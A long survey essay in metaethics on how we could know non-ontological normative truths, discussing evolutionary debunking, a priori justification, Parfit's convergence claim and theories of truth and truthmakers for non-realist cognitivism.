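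Modal Security is open to doubt. Suppose that the hypnotist, instead of tossing a coin, picked the sentence "Incest is wrong" because he liked its sound, and then made us believe it. Suppose also that he would have picked it in any circumstances that could easily have come about. If the belief is necessarily true, we could not easily have been wrong. But it seems that we should still have doubts about it if we found out where it came from.

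Clarke-Doane could answer that the method in this case is to believe whatever the hypnotist chooses, which could easily have given us false beliefs about other things. That seems right, but a critic can say something similar about evolution. Perhaps our method is to trust whatever values helped our ancestors to reproduce. We can only tell whether this method could easily have given us false beliefs if we already know something about which values are correct. Field allowed us to assume that our values are mostly correct, so this need not be a vicious circle. But then showing that our beliefs are safe seems too easy to be what people wanted. We may know that our beliefs could not easily have failed to match the truth and still not know why they match it.

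### Does it help to drop the ontology?

Robust realists and non-realist cognitivists can both give these replies. But non-realist cognitivists might hope for a better answer, because they do not think there is a normative part of reality for us to detect.

Scanlon holds that facts about reasons are not entities existing apart from us, so there is no problem about how we could be "in touch with" them. He thinks there are serious worries about normative knowledge, but that they arise within normative thinking. In his view, we have to address them one at a time by seeking reflective equilibrium, adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together.

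This helps with Mackie's complaint that we would need a special faculty for detecting values. But Field's challenge was not about how we could be in contact with numbers, and as Clarke-Doane points out, it does not seem to depend on the view that mathematics is about peculiar objects. It requires only that mathematical truths be independent of human minds and languages. People raise a similar problem about logic, although it is far from obvious that logical truths are about special objects. Street likewise argues against anyone who believes in evaluative "facts or truths" that hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including Parfit and Scanlon.

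In 2026, Attila Tanyi and Marko Jurjako discussed this question in an exchange about Jurjako's book on reasons. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, his replies to critics, Jurjako (2026) uses evolution to draw a conclusion about what reasons are, not just about what we can know. He thinks that if we can explain why people value their lives and their children without mentioning independent normative facts, such facts are superfluous. On his view, claims about reasons, if true, are best understood as truths about us.

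Tanyi expects that Parfit and Scanlon would be much less troubled by this argument than by the usual one about knowledge, because they do not believe in a robust normative reality. Jurjako replies that it is unclear how deflating the ontology makes their view more palatable, and that doing so seems to add "an additional air of mystery" about what they are committed to. He adds that his real target is the claim that truths about reasons are mind-independent.

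Each of them seems partly right. Dropping the ontology helps against one of Jurjako's arguments, because a philosopher who posits no normative entities cannot be positing superfluous ones. But the challenge was to explain why our normative beliefs match the normative truths, and Parfit and Scanlon still hold that there are such truths.

Jurjako also finds it puzzling that truths about reasons, if they are necessary and do not depend on us, fit so neatly with what creatures like us happen to care about. One of his critics, Yifan Sun, gives the example of having a reason to call his mother when she is expecting a call, but not when she is taking a nap. Sun thinks there could be a necessary truth about what anyone in such a situation has reason to do. Jurjako answers that Sun seems to have this reason because he cares about his mother, and that someone whose mother had always treated him badly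 might have no reason to call.

A non-realist cognitivist could accept this and say that caring about someone necessarily gives us certain reasons. Jurjako would then ask why caring has this importance. He can explain it more easily because he holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act if that person would be disposed to act on it when rational, so it is not surprising that our reasons fit our concerns. But on his thin notion of rationality, rational people with different concerns need not agree. Parfit could not explain the match this way, because it might leave the man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays with no reason to avoid that agony.

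### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Non-realist cognitivists can point out that mathematics faces the same challenge and few people respond by giving up arithmetic. But the challenge has an answer in mathematics that may not be available for truths about reasons.

According to the parallel postulate, if a point is not on a line, exactly one line through the point is parallel to it. This is true in the geometry most people learn at school and false in others, and mathematicians study them all. We don't have to ask which geometry is true, at least if we are not asking about physical space.

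The philosopher Mark Balaguer applies the same idea to all of mathematics. According to his "full-blooded platonism", every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects. The continuum hypothesis, for example, says that there is no infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so on Balaguer's view it is true of some sets and false of others. If we had accepted different but consistent axioms, we would have been right about different objects, so it is no surprise that our beliefs match the facts. Field agreed that this would answer his challenge. Clarke-Doane adds that the answer assumes that mathematical truths could not easily have been different.

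Saying the same about reasons would leave no coincidence to explain, but we would still have to choose what to do. Parfit's beliefs would be true of reasons, and the beliefs of the man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays would be true of something else, which we can call reasons*, so neither of them would be mistaken. The man would still have to choose between agony on Tuesday and mild discomfort on Wednesday, whereas mathematicians can study two geometries without choosing between them.

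Clarke-Doane presses this point in his book *Morality and Mathematics*. Berry reports in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* that Clarke-Doane thinks a pluralist view may answer the challenge for mathematics, and could in principle answer it for moral facts, but not for practical questions about what to do. If we are wondering whether to kill one person to save five, learning that this would be good in one sense and bad in another does not help, because we still "have to take a stand".

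Berry agrees that we have to choose, but doubts that someone who chooses must think the choice specially fitting in a way that would bring back the worry about coincidence. The man could choose discomfort on Wednesday without believing that his choice matches any independent truth. She also doubts that someone who knows what they ought to do could still wonder whether to do that or what they ought* to do, since understanding "ought" may involve being disposed to intend what one thinks one ought to do. This second dispute concerns the authority of the word "ought" more than our knowledge of what we ought to do.

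Berry's question about choice helps people who think that practical choices need not match independent truths. Parfit disagreed, since he thought that a man who chose agony on Tuesday would be making a mistake. If he was right, only some coherent sets of beliefs about reasons are true. Non-realist cognitivists then have to explain how people came to hold the true beliefs, or defend Chappell's claim that people can know normative truths without such an explanation.

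## Explaining a priori normative knowledge, and doubts that it is a priori, 2004–2026

Even if nobody can explain why our beliefs about reasons tend to match the truth, something may still justify us in holding them. Parfit and Skorupski thought that, for the most basic of these beliefs, it cannot be observation. We can test this claim on a single principle:

> If some event would be agony for someone, that is a reason for that person to want to avoid it.

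This agony principle is a pure normative claim, and subjectivists about reasons deny it.

### Why observation seems beside the point

When the agony principle applies depends on facts about the world. If an operation turns out to be painless, the patient no longer has this reason to want to avoid it, but the principle is as plausible as before. Observation does not seem able to confirm the principle either. A survey might find that everyone who has been in agony wanted it to stop, but subjectivists expect that too. If we met a man who really was indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, we would still have to decide whether he was ignoring a reason.

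Jonathan Dancy makes a similar point about particular cases. Even when we have learned all we can about a situation through our senses, he argues, we still have to work out which of its features are reasons, and for what. Dancy doubts there are any true general principles about reasons, so his argument does not depend on them.

Parfit thought that "fundamental normative truths are not about how the actual world happens to be" (quoted in Baumann 2018, *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*). That alone does not rule out learning them by observation, the way chemists learned that water is H₂O. But Parfit thought that normative concepts, unlike the concept of water, leave no gap for scientists to fill.

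A more general argument comes from A. C. Ewing, one of the last of the British intuitionists. Chudnoff, in *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, an encyclopedia entry of 2026, sets it out in steps. Applied to reasons, it goes like this:

1. If we are justified in believing anything, we are justified in some beliefs without support from others, and the rest depend on these.
2. Non-normative beliefs alone never justify a normative belief.
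3. So if we are justified in any normative beliefs, we are justified in some of them without support from other beliefs.
4. Only intuition could justify a normative belief in this way.
5. Whatever intuition justifies, it justifies a priori.
6. So if we are justified in any normative beliefs, we are justified in some of them a priori.

The second step resembles David Hume's remark that he could not see how an "ought" could follow from an "is". Kieran Setiya, Jacob Sparks and Declan Smithies have all rejected this step. We often move directly from "he is in agony" to "he has a reason to want it to stop", and the inference seems perfectly good without any principle to back it up. Chudnoff worries that a person could make such an inference for a bad reason. In his example, someone infers from their promise to look after a friend's dog that they ought to do so, but would have drawn the same conclusion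 about any dog that anyone mentioned. To infer well, they have to respond to the promise and not to the dog, and it is unclear how they could do that without already having some idea of what matters morally.

Even if the inference is good, we still end up with a priori knowledge, because we can use the inference to establish the agony principle without using any observation as evidence. Suppose that some event would be agony for someone. We infer that this person would have a reason to want to avoid it. Since we assumed nothing else about the person or the event, we can conclude that the same is true of everyone. This argument follows one that Smithies gives about promises. But a subjectivist will object to the inference for the same reason that they object to the principle, so we still need to know what justifies the inference.

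None of this shows that everyone who knows the agony principle knows it a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, an entry by Michael DePaul and Amelia Hicks that Chudnoff's replaced, describes someone who has added many pairs of even numbers and always got an even number. They may reasonably infer that the sum is always even, although a mathematician could prove it. Someone might likewise accept the agony principle because a wise friend does. So "only a priori" is too strong if it applies to each person separately. The defensible claim is that such knowledge always depends at some point on a priori justification, as the person adding even numbers depended on working out each sum.

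### Knowing by understanding

Christopher Peacocke tried to explain a priori knowledge by what it takes to have a concept. According to *The Realm of Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he placed his view between two extremes. On one, a special faculty puts us in contact with a priori truths. On the other, it follows from what certain concepts are that certain ways of forming beliefs with them give us knowledge, and nothing more needs explaining.

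Peacocke applied his view to ethics in "Moral Rationalism" (2004). Roughly, he thought that anyone who has a concept implicitly grasps the principles that define it, much as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. If the agony principle is implicit in what defines the concept of a reason, someone who believes it just because they understand it is bound to be right, as long as the concept is sound.

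Audi also thinks that understanding a self-evident principle justifies believing it, but he requires the understanding to be adequate, which takes more than knowing what the words mean and can take a good deal of reflection. This lets him explain why reasonable people disagree about self-evident principles. He also points out that a principle can be self-evident to people who do not realise that it is. For example, a nurse may know that agony gives her patients reasons without having heard of self-evidence, and a philosopher may know it while denying that anything is self-evident.

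Adequate understanding is difficult to define. If it is only what a person needs to think about the principle at all, then able subjectivists have it without seeing that the principle is true. Chudnoff asks whether a richer understanding would need a justification of its own. Suppose that people adequately understand the agony principle only when they appreciate that agony counts in favour of wanting to avoid it. We then need to know what justifies them in thinking so, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

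Concepts can also be defective. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules allow anyone who accepts a sentence A to infer "A tonk B", and anyone who accepts "A tonk B" to infer B. Together, these rules allow us to infer anything from anything. So even if the agony principle were part of the concept of a reason, we would still need some assurance that this concept is not defective in a less obvious way.

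Paul Boghossian had long defended the idea that understanding alone can justify some beliefs. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, he sharply distinguishes this from the older idea that some propositions are *true* by virtue of meaning alone. But he came to think that understanding alone cannot justify belief in substantive normative principles. According to Chudnoff, his argument is a version of Moore's. A person who fully understands such a principle can still wonder whether it is true, so understanding it cannot justify our believing it. Boghossian concluded that intuition itself must justify these beliefs.

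Understanding might appeal to a non-realist cognitivist as a source of knowledge, because it doesn't require contact with any part of reality. But Parfit thought that the basic truths about reasons are synthetic, and that subjectivists understand them but are mistaken. The more our concepts guarantee that the agony principle is true, the more subjectivists seem to have failed to grasp a concept.

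### The moral fixed points

Some non-naturalists are happy to say that their opponents have a problem with their concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argue that a set of norms would not count as a morality at all, at least for creatures like us, unless it included enough claims of this kind:

- It is wrong to torture people merely because they got in your way.
- It is wrong to humiliate people purely for fun.
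- We have some moral reason to help people in distress when it is easy and costs us very little.

They restrict these claims to beings like us in a world like ours, in case there are strange worlds where, for example, killing may not be wrong because people come back to life soon after they die. "Wrong" here means that something counts morally against the act, even if other considerations outweigh it.

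Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call these claims moral fixed points and think they are conceptual truths. On their view, concepts are abstract ways of thinking about things, and they exist whether or not anyone uses them. Each concept has a nature, and it is part of the nature of the concept *wrong* that it applies to torturing people for getting in one's way. They also think conceptual truths can be informative and far from obvious. Their example is that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, which few philosophers noticed before 1963.

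Error theorists deny all the fixed points, so on this view they suffer from a "conceptual deficiency". They need not be confused, since they may just fail to acknowledge what their own concepts imply, perhaps because Mackie's arguments impressed them.

Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, reply with an example from religion. A Christian might think that a faith must include the claim that God rewards benevolence to count as Christianity. That may be right, but the claim is still not a conceptual truth, because God's existence is not a conceptual truth. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, it is at most a conceptual truth that *if* anything is wrong, torturing people for getting in one's way is wrong, which an error theorist can accept.

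One might object that "unmarried men are bachelors" is a conceptual truth even without the condition "if anything is a bachelor". Evers and Streumer answer that being a bachelor requires nothing of the world beyond being an unmarried man, whereas torture is wrong only if acts can be wrong at all. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny this extra requirement. But then people with a rival concept, designed to apply to acts that *prevent* torture, could claim conceptual truths of their own, and nothing in the world would favour our concept over theirs.

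The agony principle looks even less like a conceptual truth than the fixed points do. The corresponding conditional would be that if anything gives anyone a reason, agony gives people a reason to want to avoid it. An error theorist can accept this conditional, but a subjectivist denies it, because subjectivists think we have many reasons but the man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays lacks this one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also decline to explain why we should care about morality rather than some other set of norms. So even if they are right about what counts as morality, they have not shown what we have reason to do in Parfit's sense.

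Their view would suit a non-realist cognitivist in one respect, because they think conceptual truths need no fact in the world to make them true. But they reject Parfit's and Scanlon's kind of realism and describe their own as "ontologically committed". The larger obstacle is again that Parfit took the basic truths to be synthetic. If the fixed points are true because of the nature of the concepts in them, they are not synthetic in his sense, however informative they are.

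### Intuitions and reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers agree with Boghossian that intuition can justify what understanding cannot. They usually think that an intuition is a way things seem, rather than a belief. George Bealer reports that it still seems to him that every property determines a set, although he knows that this leads to a contradiction. He compares this with an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after we have measured them. On this view, if it seems to us on reflection that agony gives people reasons, then until we find grounds for doubt we have some justification for believing that it does, even if this belief is synthetic.

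Whether a non-realist cognitivist can accept this depends on why intuitions justify beliefs. In earlier work, Chudnoff answers that an intuition justifies a belief because it seems to make us aware of something that makes the belief true. Parfit could not say that about the agony principle, because he thought no part of reality makes it true. Michael Huemer's simpler answer is that *any* appearance gives us some justification by default. This is compatible with Parfit's view, but Timothy Williamson objects that it is too generous. He imagines a neo-Nazi to whom it seems that he ought to take part in genocide, and whose other beliefs don't conflict with this. Huemer's principle apparently implies that the man's belief is justified. Skorupski's test of spontaneity would at least exclude convictions that the man had simply absorbed from others.

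Scanlon also starts from how things seem, but he does not let any single appearance settle a question. According to Chudnoff, he thinks justified moral beliefs ultimately rest on what "seems clearly true", once we have put it through reflective equilibrium.

For the agony principle, the process might start with two judgements that seem clear. Someone who dislikes olives has less reason to order them than someone who loves them, and the man who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays has a reason to avoid it. Subjectivism explains the first judgement well but appears to conflict with the second. We can give up subjectivism, give up the second judgement, or look for a third view. Perhaps the reasons in both cases depend on what the experience would be like, since olives taste good to some people and bad to others, while agony is terrible for anyone who feels it. If this third view also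 handles other cases well, we have more reason to accept it.

Scanlon thinks we would ideally have an overall account of which reasons we have. But he finds the existing accounts implausible, whether they start from desires, rationality or a constructivist procedure, and he doubts that anyone will find a better one. He therefore thinks we have to work out which reasons we have piece by piece. This method suits a non-realist cognitivist because it doesn't require anyone to detect anything. It can also support synthetic claims, but only because the judgements we start with are already synthetic. As with Ross's method of comparing convictions, making these judgements consistent helps only if they had some credibility to begin with.

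Critics have often complained that reflective equilibrium may only make our prejudices consistent. A slave owner to whom it seems clear that some people are fit only to serve, and whose principles agree with this, could reach a stable equilibrium without ever doubting slavery. Scanlon can reply that the man's judgements probably depend on false beliefs about the people he enslaves, or on his interest in keeping them, and that careful inquiry would reveal this to him. This is a fair answer to many real prejudices, but it relies on the man's having, or coming to have, some other belief or standard that conflicts with slavery. Scientists face the same problem in principle, but observations keep conflicting with their theories whether they like it or not. People who think about reasons also get new cases to consider, but they judge these cases with the same sensibility that may have misled them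 before.

### Perception, emotion and testimony

If we could learn basic truths about reasons from experience, experience might correct our prejudices as it corrects bad science. In Harman's example, a passer-by who sees some youths set fire to a cat seems to judge that this is wrong without inferring it. Perhaps people can just see that some acts are wrong, or that someone has a reason.

As Chudnoff notes, Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2004 that we can see that something is the case without making any inference and still be relying on background knowledge. A driver at a red light sees its colour and may also "see" that she should brake, though she doesn't see the law that requires her to. The passer-by may be more like someone who "sees" that she should brake than someone who sees that the light is red. Crow (2014) argues that non-naturalists who defend moral perception covertly rely on substantive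 a priori justification, and so have not found an alternative to it.

In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), McGrath defended a different role for perception, in which it supplies ordinary information that changes how confident we should be in moral claims. On the usual theory of probability, if I see that a man is writhing (E), my new confidence that he has a reason to want relief (R) should equal the confidence I already had in R on the supposition that E:

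new confidence in R = P(R | E) = P(R and E) / P(E).

So what I see can support a conclusion about his reasons only because I was already disposed to connect writhing with agony, and agony with reasons. McGrath can say that I learned these connections from earlier experience, but then we can ask the same question about how I learned them. I can also learn at most about one man by seeing him writhe, while the agony principle covers even people who will never exist.

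Emotions are a less promising foundation than perception. Michael Brady describes someone who feels guilty the morning after a party. Most people in this position would not conclude straight away that they had behaved badly. The guilt seems to prompt an inquiry, in which they would try to remember what they did and ask whether it was anything to feel guilty about. A driver who sees a red light has no similar question to ask.

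Agony may provide the best case for thinking that normative knowledge comes from experience. People in agony seem to need no argument to know that they have a reason to want it to stop, and someone who had never felt pain might not see why the agony principle is plausible at all. But people in agony discover only what it is like and that they desperately want it to end, and subjectivists accept both. Subjectivists deny that someone who did not care about the agony beforehand would have the same reason, and it seems that no one could feel that such a person would have it.

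Testimony is a more unusual candidate. We learn most of our early moral beliefs from our parents and teachers, and Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that we should take seriously the idea that all moral justification ultimately comes from testimony. An obvious objection is that somebody must have found out first, but this is strongest as an objection about knowledge. People can be justified in believing a rumour they heard from honest friends, even if whoever started it was guessing. So perhaps a whole society could be justified in its moral beliefs without anyone ever having had another source for them. But if those beliefs began as guesses, they would be true only by accident, and we would hardly call them knowledge.

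Robust realists could accept it if we turned out to perceive reasons, because they think there is a normative part of reality to perceive. Non-realist cognitivists could not accept this as easily. If no part of reality makes the agony principle true, it is hard to see how we could learn by perception that it is true.

### Does it matter whether the knowledge is a priori?

Williamson has questioned whether the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge is important. To support this doubt, he gave the example in a 2013 article of Norman, who knows what crimson things, red things and recent volumes of *Who's Who* look like, but has never asked himself whether all crimson things are red, or whether all recent volumes of *Who's Who* are. Norman answers the first question by imagining a sample of crimson and judging that it is red, and the second by imagining a recent volume and judging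 that it is red. Philosophers would say that he knows the first truth a priori and the second a posteriori, even though he did almost exactly the same thing in both cases.

Boghossian replies that Norman must rely on past evidence to assume that the volume he imagines is typical, but needs no such evidence about crimson. Chudnoff and Joshua Schechter suggest another test, asking what would undermine each belief. If Norman learned that he had hallucinated all the volumes and crimson things he remembers seeing, he should no longer trust his judgement about *Who's Who*, but he could still be sure that crimson is a kind of red.

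We can apply the same test to agony. Suppose someone imagines a person in agony and judges that the person would cry out and would have a reason to want the agony to stop. They then learn that everyone they ever saw who seemed to be in agony was acting. This should make them less sure that people in agony cry out, but it gives them no reason to doubt the agony principle.

Williamson also argues that past experience can improve our skill in imagining and judging things, without serving as evidence and without merely supplying us with concepts. This test does not address that point, which seems true of judgements about reasons. A doctor who has spent years with dying patients may judge better than a student what they have reason to want, though both have the same concepts. If so, when we call normative knowledge a priori, we say what our evidence is not, but leave out much of what makes someone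 a good judge. Non-realist cognitivists could accept this and still claim that observation provides no evidence for pure normative truths, but their claim would be less useful in explaining how we know those truths.

According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson holds in *Good as Usual* (2025) that normative claims often express mind-independent truths, "many of which we know". Williamson also rejects attempts to reduce the normative to something else. He calls his view "anti-exceptionalist", meaning that values and norms need no special treatment in metaphysics or in the theory of knowledge. He therefore agrees with Parfit that we know irreducible truths about value, but does not give a priori knowledge the special importance that Parfit gave it.

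### Would everyone agree under ideal conditions?

People who cannot check their beliefs by observation have to rely more on one another. Parfit worried a great deal about disagreement with philosophers who had considered the same arguments, judged other matters as well as he did, and were no more likely to be mistaken than he was. He feared that such disagreement might even threaten the view that anything matters.

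In answer, Parfit claimed that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters in ideal conditions. In these conditions, everyone would know all the relevant non-normative facts, use the same normative concepts, understand and carefully think about the relevant arguments, and be free from distorting influences such as self-interest.

Parfit needed something like this claim because he thought we know basic normative truths by finding them credible in themselves. If people in ideal conditions found incompatible principles equally credible, finding a principle credible would be a poor guide to whether it is true, and he had no other guide to offer. The claim is a prediction about what people would think, so evidence about people could count against it. But this does not make normative knowledge empirical. A mathematician who learns that several careful colleagues reached a different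 result should become less confident in her proof, even though the proof does not rely on evidence about them.

Nobody can observe these ideal conditions, and it is easy to describe them in a way that makes the claim empty. If we count anyone who rejects the agony principle as under a distorting influence, then everyone without such an influence will accept it by definition. Parfit therefore had to identify distorting influences without assuming which beliefs are true. He could do this for self-interest, since we can often tell when a belief suits the person who holds it. But subjectivists have nothing to gain by denying that the man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays has a reason to avoid it, so it is harder to identify what might be distorting their beliefs.

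Parfit tried to reduce the apparent disagreement in another way, by arguing that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides", because their theories lead to the same principles. Kantians, in his version, accept the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. Consequentialists accept the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Contractualists accept the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that everyone has strong enough reasons to want things to go best, impartially considered, so everyone could rationally will the consequentialist's principles. He thought these principles are also very likely to be the ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

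Many Kantians and others dispute these steps, but Baumann grants them for the sake of argument. He objects that even if the three theories agree about which acts are wrong, they still disagree about *why*. If a man breaks a promise to visit his dying father because he would rather watch football, all three theories may condemn this. The consequentialist explains that things would go worse if everyone accepted a principle allowing it. The Kantian explains that not everyone could rationally will such a principle, and the contractualist explains that someone could reasonably reject the principle.

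Baumann compares this with a problem in the philosophy of science. Two physical theories might fit all possible observations but explain them in incompatible ways, so the evidence would not settle which theory, if either, is true. Some philosophers take this possibility as a reason not to believe in the unobservable things such theories describe. Baumann suggests that moral truths are open to similar doubt if moral theories agree on every verdict but explain those verdicts differently. In a later book chapter, *Parfit and the Case Study of Case Studies*, Baumann (2025) describes Parfit's argument as arguably the most thorough case study of this problem in ethics.

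Parfit could reply that the three theories have become one, on which an act is wrong when it breaks a principle that passes all three tests. But we could still ask whether the act is wrong because the principle passes all three tests or only because it passes one of them. This matters a good deal to a non-realist cognitivist, because pure normative truths concern explanations as well as verdicts. People could agree about every act that anyone will ever perform and still disagree about these truths. Subjectivists and their opponents, for example, agree that practically every actual person has a reason to avoid agony, but disagree about whether the reason comes from what the person wants or from what the agony would be like.

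Even agreement about explanations would not be enough if it had the wrong cause. Suppose five thinkers independently answer a yes-or-no question on which we are undecided, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. So if they all agree, the odds are more than seven to one that they are right. But if four of them learned their answer from the fifth, their agreement is no more evidence than one opinion, and the odds are only three to two. If they answered independently but each had only a 40% chance of being right, their agreement would make the odds more than seven to one that they were all wrong.

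People in Parfit's ideal conditions would not be independent in this way. They would share an evolutionary history, and perhaps a culture that taught them which arguments to find persuasive. Removing self-interest and factual mistakes would leave these common influences in place. Their agreement would be good evidence of the truth only if we already had grounds for thinking people like them are better than chance at recognising reasons.

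## What could make such claims true? Objections and repairs, 2016–2026

People can be better than chance at recognising reasons only if some claims about reasons are true and others are false. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen asked what could distinguish the true claims from the false ones if, as Parfit thought, no part of reality makes the true ones true. Akhlaghi and Mintz-Woo both recount that he went through the main theories of truth and argued that Parfit could accept only one of them, which is unattractive for other reasons.

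### Six theories of truth

On the correspondence theory, the claim that we have reason to avoid future agony is true only if it matches a fact that includes a relation of counting in favour. Parfit stopped applying this theory to claims about reasons when he gave up alethic realism.

Deflationism seems to suit him much better. If "it is true that we have reason to avoid agony" adds nothing to "we have reason to avoid agony", then nothing further has to exist for the claim to be true. Suikkanen objected that a deflationist about truth must also decide what to mean by "fact", and that both options lead to trouble:

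- Suppose that "it is a fact that" also adds nothing. Then everyone who thinks that we have reason to avoid agony believes in a normative fact, and non-realist cognitivists can no longer say that robust realists go wrong by believing in such facts.
- Suppose instead that facts are parts of reality. Non-realist cognitivists must then say that there are no normative facts. Some error theorists agree, but advise us to keep our moral beliefs because they are useful. If calling a belief true adds nothing to it, these error theorists can call their own moral beliefs true, and it is hard to see what they and Parfit disagree about.

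A defender of non-realist cognitivism can resist the charge that it collapses into an error theory. Error theorists who keep their moral beliefs still think, at least when doing philosophy, that those beliefs are false. If deflationists about truth are right, thinking it false that we have a reason to avoid agony is just thinking that we have no such reason. Parfit thought, even when doing philosophy, that we do have one. An error theorist who always agreed with him about this would have given up the error theory.

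Tiefensee argues in *Relaxing about Moral Truths* that the disagreement between relaxed realists and error theorists is harder to state in general terms. Relaxed realists think that "there are moral truths" is itself a moral claim, not a metaphysical one. This is easy to accept for particular truths, since "it is true that snooping is wrong" is equivalent to "snooping is wrong". But relaxed realists may disagree about whether snooping is wrong, and someone else may be sure that some moral claims are true without knowing which. All they seem to share is a very long list of alternatives: either snooping is wrong or it isn't, or betraying a confidence is permissible or it isn't, and so on. This looks like a truth of logic, and an error theorist can accept it by saying that snooping isn't wrong. Tiefensee rejects three attempts to do better and concludes that relaxed realists must rethink what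 separates them from error theorists. There may be a simpler answer for reasons, since non-realist cognitivists all believe that some fact or other would count in favour of something, and error theorists about reasons deny this.

The next two theories make truths about reasons depend on people. According to the coherence theory, a claim is true if it belongs to the most coherent set of beliefs. People could have ended up with a different set, in which case agony might have given us no reason to avoid it. Mintz-Woo adds that the most coherent set might even reverse morality, so that every right act was wrong. A coherence theorist could say that the most coherent set in the actual world determines what is true in every possible world. This would make the truths necessary, but only by guaranteeing that the actual set contains no mistakes. According to a simple form of pragmatism, a claim is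 true if believing it has good results. But a patient who needs a painful operation tomorrow might do better if she didn't believe she had any reason to avoid pain. Non-realist cognitivists should accept these objections, because they think truths about reasons do not depend on which beliefs fit together or have good results.

Crispin Wright suggested that truth in some domains might be what he called *superassertibility*. A claim is superassertible if we could obtain information that would justify asserting it, and this justification would survive any further scrutiny and any further information. Superassertibility does not require a special part of reality, but it does involve justification, which is a matter of having good reasons. Something must therefore also make it true that some information S justifies the claim about agony. If this too is true because it is superassertible, there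 must be information S\* that justifies it, information S\*\* that justifies the claim about S\*, and so on without end. Suikkanen doubted that there could be so much information.

One reply is that a single piece of reflection about agony might support every claim in the series. That would reduce the information needed, but the truth of each claim about reasons would still depend on the truth of another. The theory also implies that if Parfit's view of agony on future Tuesdays and the indifferent man's view could both survive unlimited scrutiny, both would be true, although they contradict each other. It therefore works only if people would agree in ideal conditions, which Parfit hoped but could not show.

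This leaves primitivism, the view that truth is a simple, unanalysable property. Suikkanen argued that, for claims about reasons, this property would also have to be non-natural, since scientists do not study simple properties of propositions. Parfit would then have replaced a mysterious property of acts with an equally mysterious property of propositions. Primitivism would also fail to explain why inquiry aims at truth, or why we should not assert what is untrue.

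A primitivist about truth can answer that truth is the same simple property whether a claim is about reasons or about milk in the fridge, so it is no more mysterious in one case than in the other. However, the milk explains why the claim about the fridge is true, while nothing of that sort explains why the agony principle is true. A non-realist cognitivist can therefore accept one theory of truth for all claims, but still has to say why only some truths need this kind of explanation.

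### One kind of truth or several?

Veluwenkamp proposed that truth is not the same property in every domain. Claims about stars might be true because they correspond to reality, and claims about reasons might be true in some other way. This would allow Parfit to reject Suikkanen's assumption that one theory of truth must cover everything.

Mintz-Woo thinks this proposal has serious problems. Stars and reasons may differ greatly without there being two kinds of truth. People also argue validly from premises in different domains. The argument about the medicine has one premise about what the medicine does and another about what counts as a reason. If these premises are true in different senses, it is not clear in what sense the conclusion has to be true. Pluralists usually answer that there is also a general kind of truth, which valid arguments preserve and which claims about stars and claims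 about reasons have in different ways. They would still have to say in what way claims about reasons are true, and so would have to return to Suikkanen's list.

In any case, Parfit said that truths about stars and truths about reasons are both true in the strongest sense. Mintz-Woo turns this into an argument that reasons must be part of reality:

1. Claims about stars and claims about reasons are true in the same, strongest sense.
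2. The strongest theories of truth are those on which something must exist for a claim to be true.
3. Claims about stars are true in this strong sense.
4. So claims about reasons are also true only if something exists to make them true.

Parfit would reject the second step. By "the strongest sense" he meant that truths about reasons are not merely true in a story or for some people, not that more has to exist for them to be true. A deflationist can likewise say that arithmetic is true without qualification, and Mintz-Woo gives no independent reason to measure the strength of a kind of truth by what it requires to exist.

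Mintz-Woo is more persuasive when he defends platonists against Parfit's complaint that their claim is unclear. Parfit believed that there are merely possible things, such as unbuilt bridges, and that being actual is very different from being merely possible. A philosopher who believes only in actual things could make the same complaint about Parfit's claim. Nobody can observe an unbuilt bridge or a number. If Parfit was entitled to his claim about possible things, he could not dismiss the platonist's claim about abstract things as unclear.

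Mintz-Woo concludes that naturalists can still argue that their theories are simpler, because Parfit has not shown that irreducible truths about reasons carry no ontological commitments. He thinks this also makes Parfit's agreement with Railton and Gibbard less secure, since both had accepted that Parfit's claims carried none. But his argument does not show that these truths do carry such commitments. To settle that, we need to know what gives a claim ontological commitments.

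### Akhlaghi's reconstruction

Akhlaghi suggests separating the question of what truth is from the question of what in the world explains why a claim is true. Truthmaker theorists study the second question. If a rose is red, its being red explains why "the rose is red" is true, not the other way around. The rose, or its being red, is the truthmaker. This explanation is not causal, since the rose doesn't do anything to the sentence.

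Many truthmaker theorists accept *truthmaker maximalism*, the view that every truth has a truthmaker. They use it to identify what they call ontological cheats. Presentists, for instance, think that only present things exist, but also that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Maximalists complain that presentists accept this truth about Caesar without accepting anything that could make it true. Non-realist cognitivists seem to do the same with truths about reasons.

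On Akhlaghi's reading, Parfit did not cheat, because he openly rejected maximalism. Parfit could accept that ordinary truths about roses have truthmakers while denying that pure normative truths have any. He could then replace Quine's test with one on which a theory commits us only to what must exist to make its claims true. If nothing makes the agony principle true, accepting it does not commit us to the existence of anything, even though it is about reasons.

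The idea that some normative truths have no truthmakers clears up several of Parfit's more puzzling remarks. Saying that reasons exist in a "non-ontological" sense just means that some truths without truthmakers are about reasons. These truths don't depend on what exists, so they would hold even if nothing existed, though mixed truths still depend partly on the world. A person who denies the agony principle is making a mistake about reasons, not denying that some peculiar object exists. Even whether the principle is true for everyone becomes a question about reasons, because there is no truthmaker whose nature could settle it.

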